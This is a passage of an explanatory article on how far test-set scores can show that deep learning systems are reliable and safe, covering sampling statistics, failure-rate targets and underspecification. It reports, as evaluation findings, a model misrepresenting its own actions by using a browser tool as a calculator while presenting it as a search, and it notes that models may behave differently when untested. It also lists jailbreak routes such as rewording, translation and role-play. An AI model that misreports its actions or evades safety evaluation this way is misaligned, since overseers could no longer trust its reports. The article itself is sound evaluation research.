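# Trustworthiness and Safety of Deep Learning Systems Beyond Test-Set Performance

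## What does a test-set score tell us, and what does it leave out?

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. To make a program that finds pneumonia in chest X-rays, a developer collects thousands of X-rays that doctors have already labelled, and a training procedure fits a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to them. Systems of this kind now read medical scans, locate pedestrians for automated cars and, as large language models, write text and code. People usually judge them by how often they are right on a test set, a collection of cases not used in training. Whether anyone should rely on such a system depends on that score and on much else.

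### Training and testing

A neural network turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into a score for each possible answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple curve or cut-off to each sum. The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a computer runs the network on labelled examples and uses a formula called the loss to measure how far the outputs are from the labels. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds, the outputs match most of the labels. Large language models are first trained the same way, with the next fragment of existing text as the label, and then trained further on what a good answer looks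 like.

High accuracy on the training examples is very weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones. *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Generalization in Classification*, explains that a program could reach perfect training accuracy by storing every picture with its label and looking the answer up, but it would then have to guess on any new picture. Developers therefore hold some data back, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) calls the holdout method. They train the model on one part of the data, often use another part (the validation set) to choose between versions of the model, and use the test set for the final measurement.

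Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model gets right, and the error rate is the share it gets wrong. Suppose a pneumonia model errs on 50 of 1,000 test X-rays, an error rate of 5%. A hospital would rather know the error rate over all the X-rays that could have come from the same source, but nobody can measure that directly. The 1,000 cases give an estimate, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different one. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The standard error here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), about 0.7 percentage points, and roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate give a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.4%. The 95% means that if someone drew many new test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

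The width of the confidence interval around a measured error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test cases, so halving the width takes four times as many cases. For a model whose error rate could be anything, *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates that a 95% interval of plus or minus one percentage point requires about 10,000 cases.

This arithmetic assumes that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (iid), meaning that each was drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. The score carries over to new cases only if they also come from that distribution. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that this matters because networks exploit correlations between inputs and labels. If training and test data come from the same distribution, every correlation that held in training will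 hold in testing with the same strength. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, add that there must be enough test data and that it must be independent of the model. They also note that nobody can test the iid assumption directly. It guides data collection and limits the population for which the estimate is valid.

Test data stops being independent when developers use it to choose between models, and they can do this without noticing the problem. If a team tries twenty models on one test set, and each result independently has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that at least one misleads is about 64%. Picking the model with the best score then tends to pick a lucky one. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Researchers had tuned their models for years against ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, when Recht and colleagues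 built a new test set by following the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same and the gap was smaller for the newer, more accurate models. If overfitting to the old test set had caused the gap, it should not have shrunk for those models, so Recht and colleagues blamed subtle differences in how the pictures were collected. On that reading, repeated use of the test set was a smaller problem than the difficulty of sampling the same distribution twice, even for people who set out to do so.

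### From the test to actual use

A hospital or a car maker wants to know how the system will behave in its own setting. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) sets out three conditions for inferring this from safety tests of language models. The test must have enough cases, the cases must represent actual use, and the model's good behaviour must extend beyond the particular cases tested. AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, shows how each condition can fail even if a model declines all of them.

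If a model has no failures in 520 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would pass all 520 cases 59% of the time, while one that fails once in a hundred would do so 0.5% of the time. The test is therefore strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones, which take many more cases to rule out.

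Even 520 may overstate the amount of evidence, since such lists often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a typical group of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The score also depends on whether prompts or responses are counted. In its published summary of Claude 2, an early model, Anthropic reported a harmful response on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the summary did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur observes that users receive responses, so the rate that concerns them cannot be calculated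 from the published figures.

Test cases also have to resemble the inputs a system will actually receive. Engineers call the probabilities of different inputs in use the operational profile. Kaur compared two public lists of harmful prompts, including AdvBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure based on word frequencies, the listed prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur concedes that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the queries came from ordinary users. A list of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic, and it might still be close to what attackers send. Regardless of this comparison, a failure may occur only on inputs that are almost absent from the test but very common in use, so a perfect score on one distribution puts no limit on failures under another unless there is some reason to connect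 the two.

In medicine, there is sometimes good reason to treat a test set as a random sample of the cases a model will be used on. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) considers a test on every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, those images amount to a random sample for that hospital. Applying the result to another hospital also requires assuming that its X-rays follow the same distribution. Representative test data is harder to get for driving. Carmakers state an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, such as particular roads, weather and hours. But *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) argues that no such description can list everything that will appear in front of a camera. Its example is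 the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw and which many datasets do not contain. A detection network would generally label the rider a pedestrian. This kind of difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

Enlarging an unrepresentative test may not make its score accurate, as Goldman and Tsotsos show with a result from survey statistics. Let N be the number of images the model could meet and n the number in the test. The expected squared error of the score is approximately ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ², where σ² is the variance of the model's correctness from image to image and ρ is the correlation between an image's being picked for the test and the model's getting it right. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but ρ is larger if the test's builders favour clear, well-lit pictures. At a correlation of 0.1, a test containing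 half of all possible images is no more accurate than a random sample of 100. Similarly, one opinion survey of 250,000 people who were not chosen at random was about as accurate as a random sample of ten.

Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that test sets offer little statistical foundation for judging vision systems, except where random sampling is possible. They seem right about what a conveniently collected set of images can prove by itself. Their conclusion is less informative about how wrong scores usually are, because we cannot determine ρ from the sample and the formula's worst case need not be typical. Model rankings stayed stable on the rebuilt ImageNet, which suggests that scores from imperfect samples still carry information, at least for comparing models. But the absolute scores changed, which matters for safety because safety targets are absolute numbers.

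Finally, the model also has to behave well on cases outside the test. It may refuse the 520 requests because it learned in training to refuse their particular wording. Published attacks have obtained harmful answers by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play. Testing more requests with the original phrasing would not reveal this weakness. Kaur therefore wants testers to report, alongside the main score, how consistent a model is across rewordings and how much worse it does against new types of attack.

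### Reliability, safety and trustworthiness

Part of the vocabulary for describing what a test-set score leaves out comes from dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems fail and how to prevent those failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the field's standard definitions. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have either without the other. For example, an automated car that stops at every doubtful shadow may be safe but fail at its job, while a component that almost never errs is unsafe if its one error kills someone. Test-set accuracy is closer to reliability than to safety because it counts errors without measuring their consequences.

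AI researchers tend to define trustworthiness more broadly than dependability engineers do. Avižienis and colleagues treat it as essentially the same as dependability, the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They consider a system dependable if its failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, starts from reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability, then adds accuracy, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, interpretability and ethical conduct, and leaves the list open. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) still describes two literatures, one organised around such properties and another around safety arguments and operational design domains. An engineer may therefore call a system trustworthy and an AI researcher may deny it, even if they agree on all the facts about it.

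*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as trustworthy only with respect to a stated contract, meaning some behaviour that people expect of it. The model is trustworthy to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. A model can keep the contract "detects pneumonia in adults at this hospital" while breaking the contract "performs equally well for men and women".

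### Warranted trust

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is an attitude of the person who relies on it. In the account of Jacovi and colleagues, a person trusts a model when she believes it will keep the contract and accepts the risk that it will not. Her trust is warranted if the model's actual ability causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic tool because its screens look polished. Tools with polished screens may well make good predictions too, but her trust is unwarranted because it would stay the same if someone secretly made the predictions worse. Researchers can test for this by measuring users' trust, degrading or improving the model, and measuring trust again. The change shows how much of the trust was warranted. Unwarranted trust can still be at the right level by accident, as when the tool with the polished screens happens to be good. *A Systematic Review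 on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) therefore distinguishes appropriate trust from warranted trust.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Trust is intrinsic when a user understands the model's real reasoning and finds that it matches good reasoning for the task, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. This requires some transparency and a user who knows what good reasoning would be. Extrinsic trust is based on the system's behavior in tests or in observed use, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses.

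A test-set score can support only extrinsic trust, which Jacovi and colleagues describe as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme. That trust is warranted only if the labels are right, the test cases represent what the model is trusted to do, and the cases it later meets in use stay close to them. The metric must also capture what people care about, which is easy to overlook. For example, the ImageNet competition counted an answer as correct if the right label appeared among five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model could offer "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer and be counted as fully correct.

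An average score can also hide useful differences between groups. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a yes-or-no classifier with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin flip. If an explanation reveals that the classifier is usually right about one group of people and usually wrong about another, a user can rely on it for the first group and ignore it for the second, even though its overall score hasn't changed.

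Even an accurate score may reveal little about rare, disastrous failures or about how two models with equal scores will differ in use. It does not show what happens when conditions change or when someone tries to deceive the system, or whom the system's errors harm and how badly. A model might also behave differently when it is not being tested. The score also does not show how the model reaches its answers, how carefully its developers built and checked it, or which monitors, backup systems and people are in place to catch its mistakes.

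## Can testing alone show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos put the error rate of the best ImageNet classifiers at about one photograph in a hundred, even when the classifier gets five guesses per photograph. Engineers and regulators often demand rates of one in a million or one in a billion for failures that could kill people. The lower the target, the more test cases it takes to show that a system meets it.

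### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from actual use. The system passes each test with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it passes every test, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the failure rate at which this result would have a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

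If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 0.1%. Supporting a target failure rate p therefore takes at least 3/p tests without a failure, so a target of one failure in a billion takes three billion tests.

These numbers are a minimum because they assume that no test fails. A system whose true failure rate is half the target would fail at least once in 3/p tests about 78% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a formula for planning a test that good systems usually pass. It takes about 32/p tests, roughly ten times as many as the rule of three, to have a 95% chance of accepting a system at half the target rate and a 95% chance of rejecting one exactly at the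 target.

### Required failure rates

The figure of one in a billion comes from aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace it to a rule that no catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, should be expected during the whole operational life of all airplanes of one type. Those airplanes make between 10⁸ and 10⁹ flights in total, each about 90 minutes long, so the failure rate has to be around 10⁻⁹ per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos give 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the limit for each key component and 10⁻⁷ for the whole aircraft.

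One limit cited for road vehicles is 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour. Bloomfield and Rushby start instead from American accident statistics, which show a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. A self-driving car with one death per billion miles would be about ten times safer. At 30 miles per hour, that is 3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, which they round up to 10⁻⁷. They doubt that the public would accept this rate. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany, a tenth of the country's present total, would be a disaster. If people want cars to be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target is about as strict as the one for aircraft.

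The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, sorts safety equipment into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by the risk involved. Each level limits how often equipment may fail dangerously, per use for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for equipment that runs continuously. The table shows the limits that Goldman and Tsotsos list and the amount of failure-free testing that the rule of three requires for each.

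| Level | Maximum failures per use | Clean uses needed | Maximum failures per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Testing alone could in principle support every per-use limit, since a test of 30,000 independent cases is large but possible. The hourly limits are harder to support. With 1,000 copies running at once, testing would take less than two weeks for SIL 1 and about four months for SIL 2, but 34 years for SIL 4.

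These limits apply to dangerous failures of a piece of equipment, but a network's errors are often harmless. A car may misread one camera image and read the next one correctly, or a guard, a separate component that checks the network's output, may catch the mistake. The network can therefore have a higher error rate than the car's target accident rate, but someone has to show how often the rest of the car prevents these errors from causing harm.

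### 115,000 years of testing

Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that establishing the aviation target by testing alone would take about 10⁹ hours, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. Their estimate uses a weaker standard than a 95% bound. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, its chance of running for another n hours without failing is about one half. This follows from treating all failure rates as equally plausible beforehand, which makes the chance of surviving a further t hours n/(n + t). A 95% bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, so testing alone is infeasible on either standard.

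Aircraft can be certified because engineers examine their design and construction for faults as well as testing them. Methods such as conservative Bayesian inference combine the confidence gained from that examination with a feasible amount of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody can currently understand a neural network well enough to gain that kind of confidence in it.

They add that even modest targets, such as one failure in a thousand, are hard to establish by testing. Testers must draw cases at random from an accurate operational profile, reproduce the real environment and judge every result correctly. Future use must also resemble past use, which may no longer hold if the environment changes or the software is updated after testing.

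### How far a clean result should change our minds

A test with no failures may still be useful evidence even if it is too short to show that the model meets its target failure rate. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model has a higher failure rate, divided by its probability if the model has a lower one. The odds that the model has the higher rate after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

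Suppose a model gives harmful responses to either 1% or 0.5% of harmful requests, and both rates are equally likely at first. It is then tested on 520 such requests, the number in AdvBench, and gives no harmful responses. The chance of this result is 0.99⁵²⁰, or 0.54%, if the rate is 1%, and 0.995⁵²⁰, or 7.4%, if the rate is 0.5%. The ratio of these chances is 0.073, so the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%.

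If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the chances of a clean run are 59.4% and 77.1%, and the ratio is 0.77. The same person should lower their belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 44%. The change is small partly because the two rates are close together, but a wider gap would not help much, since the ratio would still be 0.59 if the alternative were a model that never fails.

The ratio is approximately e raised to the power −n × (the difference between the two rates), so if both rates are ten times lower, about ten times as many prompts are needed. When the lower rate is half the higher one, Kaur calculates that halving the odds that the model has the higher rate takes 138 clean prompts if that rate is 1% and 1,386 if it is 0.1%. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should require a ratio of 0.01,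 which takes 915 clean prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that any result can change the odds within a given testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a run with no failures cannot halve the odds if the higher failure rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

A single failure can be stronger or weaker evidence than a clean run, depending on which failure rates are being compared. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful response in 520 multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, a bigger change than a clean run would make. If they are 1% and 0.5%, the same result favours the lower rate by about seven to one, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five harmful responses on average.

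Testers can also gain evidence by using better tests. As an illustration, Kaur assumes that a skilled attacker's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe are divided by nine. Getting the same evidence from a fixed list would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. To use this method, a laboratory would have to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and almost none report this. The campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts the attacker sends, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones.

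### Are test images a random sample?

All of these calculations assume that the test cases are random draws. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that image test sets rarely are. The people who build these sets usually choose a list of categories and fill each one with pictures from web searches or their own cameras. This is quota sampling, and a picture that nobody has put online has no chance of entering a test set collected from the web.

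In their error formula, ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ², ρ is the correlation between whether an image is picked and whether the model gets it right. If ρ is 0.1, which social scientists consider small, even a test on half of all possible images can have a typical error of five percentage points. They conclude that a test needs at least half of all images to get within five points, or 5 × 10¹⁹ images if there are 10²⁰.

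This conclusion does not follow, because in a small sample the correlation ρ between an image being picked and the model getting it right cannot be 0.1. Nearly all the images the model gets right are outside the sample, as are nearly all those it gets wrong, so being picked can explain very little of the difference between them. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves show that ρ² is at most n/(N − n) for a sample of n images from a population of N, when n is less than half of N. A sample would have to contain about 1% of all images before ρ could reach 0.1. For a million images out of 10²⁰, the largest possible ρ is 10⁻⁷.

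However, even much smaller correlations are harmful. With a million images out of 10²⁰, the square root of (N − n)/n is 10⁷. If the standard deviation σ is 0.5, its largest possible value, a correlation of 10⁻⁸ gives an error of 10⁻⁸ × 10⁷ × 0.5, or five percentage points. The formula for effective sample size in *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) implies that those million images are about as informative as 100 random ones.

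A correlation of 10⁻⁸ is hard to grasp intuitively, but we can restate it as a preference for easy pictures. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will score 55% if the builders are 1.22 times as likely to pick an image it gets right as one it gets wrong. For a model with a true accuracy of 90% to score 95%, they have to be about 2.1 times as likely. A preference of that size seems possible if the builders discard blurred, dark or ambiguous photographs.

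These ratios do not depend on the number of images, so collecting more images in the same way leaves the bias unchanged. It only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value, to about plus or minus 0.1 points for a million images. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of a poll for the 2024 American presidential election, calls this effect the big data paradox.

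Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, objected to using the formula on large COVID-19 surveys because it applies only to estimates of a population value and leaves out measurement error. In an image test, wrong labels are measurement errors.

### Sampling from real use

Random samples are possible where an organisation already records every case, as hospitals do with X-rays and chat services do with conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random points in past ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared these predicted rates with the rates they measured after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

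OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, with a median error of 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates did about as well overall, but the simulation was usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They found that their largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated software environment and the real one, and less from changes in what users asked for. Testing on a random sample of inputs is therefore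 not enough if the test conditions differ from those in real use.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. That limit is good enough for many purposes, but a one-in-a-million failure would still occur about once a day in a service that answers a million queries a day.

Another difficulty is that language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully on a single try. When given each request 10,000 times, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

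Rare-event methods need fewer samples because they make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for that change. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm much lower rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes ordinary sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

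### Modelling the operational profile

If testers cannot sample from real use, they can try to describe it. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with photographs of 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on random photographs of them would be 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real proportions.

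Wiesbrock applies the same idea to automatic trains. The model lists what a train can encounter, including types of track, signals, weather and vehicles at crossings. It divides each property into classes and gives each class a probability. Modellers describe how the properties depend on one another, for instance that high-speed lines have fewer tight curves, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can draw new cases from the model or use it to reweight results they already have.

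Ideally, the modellers would keep dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources, but considers a rough model better than none. That seems right for estimating average accuracy, but much less convincing for rare failures, which may come from something the modellers left out. For example, nobody building early driving datasets foresaw the electric scooter.

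The profile matters just as much for a language model. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites scores of 90.9% and 55.2% for GPT-4o on two reading tests. If 80% of a user's work consisted of the easier task and 20% of the harder one, accuracy would be about 84%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 62%.

Usage logs can supply the proportions, though a short log leaves them uncertain. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore gives each category of request a range of probabilities. If m of M logged requests fall into a category, the range runs from m/(M + s) to (m + s)/(M + s), where s is a small number that sets the weight given to prior uncertainty. With s = 2, a category that never appeared among 1,000 requests could still make up 0.2% of use. A system that always failed on that category could then exceed the SIL 3 limit of one failure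 per thousand uses, even if it handled everything else perfectly.

### Proving part of the input space

Some inputs may not need testing, because a computer can prove that the program handles them correctly. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines such proofs with sampling. Its tool divides the possible inputs into regions according to the program's branch conditions. For each region, the tool tries to prove that the program is correct on every input or incorrect on every input, and it samples from the regions where it cannot find a proof.

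In one example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers. A verification tool proves that the monitor is right for every input below 50, which covers 99.43% of the inputs it receives in use. About one in 175 random inputs falls in the remaining region, so testing only there makes each test about 175 times as informative.

Let w be the share of use that the proof does not cover. If the program fails on a fraction q of the inputs in that share and never fails on the rest, its overall failure rate is w × q. To support an overall target t, testers need to show only that q is at most t/w, which takes 3w/t clean tests. For a target of 10⁻⁹, a proof that covers all but a thousandth of use reduces the number of tests from three billion to three million. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 tests are enough.

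These savings are calculated, and the experimental results were more mixed. Ray and Thakkar obtained an exact rate for 59 of 126 benchmark programs, compared with 51 using proof alone. Ordinary sampling gave a narrower typical interval and did better on 62 of the programs. The combination was most useful when failures were rare and concentrated in a few regions.

The benchmarks were also ordinary programs working on whole numbers, which are much easier to reason about than neural networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for neural networks that computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe, given a distribution of inputs.

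Both methods require knowing the distribution of inputs. In Ray and Thakkar's calculation, 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ only if the unproved region accounts for a millionth of use. If it accounts for a ten-thousandth, the same tests support only 10⁻⁷. For a camera on a car, someone would have to specify how often every kind of image occurs, which Goldman and Tsotsos expect to be extremely difficult.

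## Why can models with the same score behave differently in use?

A large random sample from the right distribution shows how often a model errs on that distribution, but not which cues in the input the model follows. Two models can get the same test cases right by following different cues, and they will give different answers on inputs where those cues point to different answers.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case built from images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour always went with digit size. A network could use either shape or colour to get the right answer. After training on 60,000 examples, ordinary networks made no errors on held-out images. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, which could break the link between colour and shape. The networks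 disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of these edits, as often as colour-based labels did.

### Underspecification

A pipeline is everything that goes into producing a model (the data, the network design, the training procedure). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models whose average loss on cases from the training distribution is within a small margin of the lowest the network design can achieve. Underspecification is harmless if these models all behave alike in use. If they don't, the pipeline may return a bad one even though a good one exists, because their losses are too close for a test set to tell them apart.

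D'Amour and colleagues show that underspecification also occurs outside neural networks, in a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only that difference. An illness with β = 1.25 and D = 1 grows at a rate of 0.25 per day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 10. But the model predicts that about 2% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second. Which pair the fitting procedure finds depends on the starting value chosen for D.

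Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose two candidate explanations agree on everything that can occur in the training data but disagree on a share d of the possible interventions, such as edits to an image. Someone who sees only the training data has to give the same answers whichever candidate is true. Their error rates on the interventions under the two candidates must add up to at least d, so in one of the two cases they are wrong at least d/2 of the time, however many training examples they have seen.

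### When the training data favour the wrong cue

Shortcut learning means relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. An underspecified pipeline allows a model to learn a shortcut but doesn't require it, whereas in other cases a model needs the shortcut to get the best test score.

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink before surgery. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 moles with and without ink and gave the pictures to a network approved as a medical device in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*). Of the 107 benign moles, the network wrongly flagged 17 as melanoma without ink and 58 with it. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the number fell to 3. They suspect that melanomas were marked with ink more often than benign moles in the training images.

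D'Amour and colleagues point out that when doctors have marked some images in ink, the best-scoring network would have to use the marks. A mark may reflect things the picture doesn't show, so a network that ignored it would do worse on a test set with the same marks. They call this a structural failure, and every well-trained model will share it. Removing it lowers test accuracy unless someone collects different data. With underspecification, by contrast, another model with the same score would behave better in use.

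Retraining the model a few times gives a rough diagnosis. If some of the retrained models fail and others don't, a good model can be learned from the data. If they all fail in the same way, the data may be at fault, or the training procedure may tend to produce models that rely on one cue. The digit networks appear to be an example of the second case, since they could have achieved the same perfect score by using shape.

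### Changing only the random seed

D'Amour and colleagues tested for underspecification by training the same pipeline repeatedly with different random seeds. A seed is an arbitrary starting number for the random number generator that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The researchers checked that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores, then ran stress tests, which evaluate each model on inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour.

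The stress tests took three forms. A stratified test splits the test set into groups, such as patients with different skin types, and compares accuracy between them. A shifted test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures from another camera. A contrastive test uses inputs that differ from each other in only one way and checks whether the output changes when it should not.

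The shifted tests on photographs used 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger one called BiT. Both models were tested on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

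| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. If their scores on pixelated pictures follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy on standard ImageNet did not predict which copies would be more accurate on damaged pictures.

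Still, the average fell by 56 points, so most of the drop was common to all the copies. Even the best of the 50 fails on most pixelated pictures. Copies with similar accuracy can also disagree often. On ObjectNet, the copies of ResNet-50 were all about 26% accurate, yet two of them typically gave different answers for 51% of the pictures, compared with 16% on ImageNet.

The medical results come from smaller samples. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in pictures from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the copies' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of pictures was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also checked how closely two copies' predicted risks matched how often patients had the disease. The copies' results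 were almost identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the fifth, so a clinic with that camera could get different risk estimates depending on the seed.

The evidence on skin types is weaker. Ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions varied in accuracy within several groups of patients, but the variation was hard to explain by chance in only one of four groups (p = 0.03). If chance explained all the variation, at least one of the four groups would still give a p-value that low about 11% of the time. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

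One of the contrastive tests used BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to rate how similar two sentences are. For each profession, the researchers measured how much the similarity rating between sentences such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "a man" replaced "a woman". They then correlated this change with the actual share of women in each job. Across 100 copies of the model, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the copies agreed with human similarity ratings about equally well.

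### How much of the variation is real?

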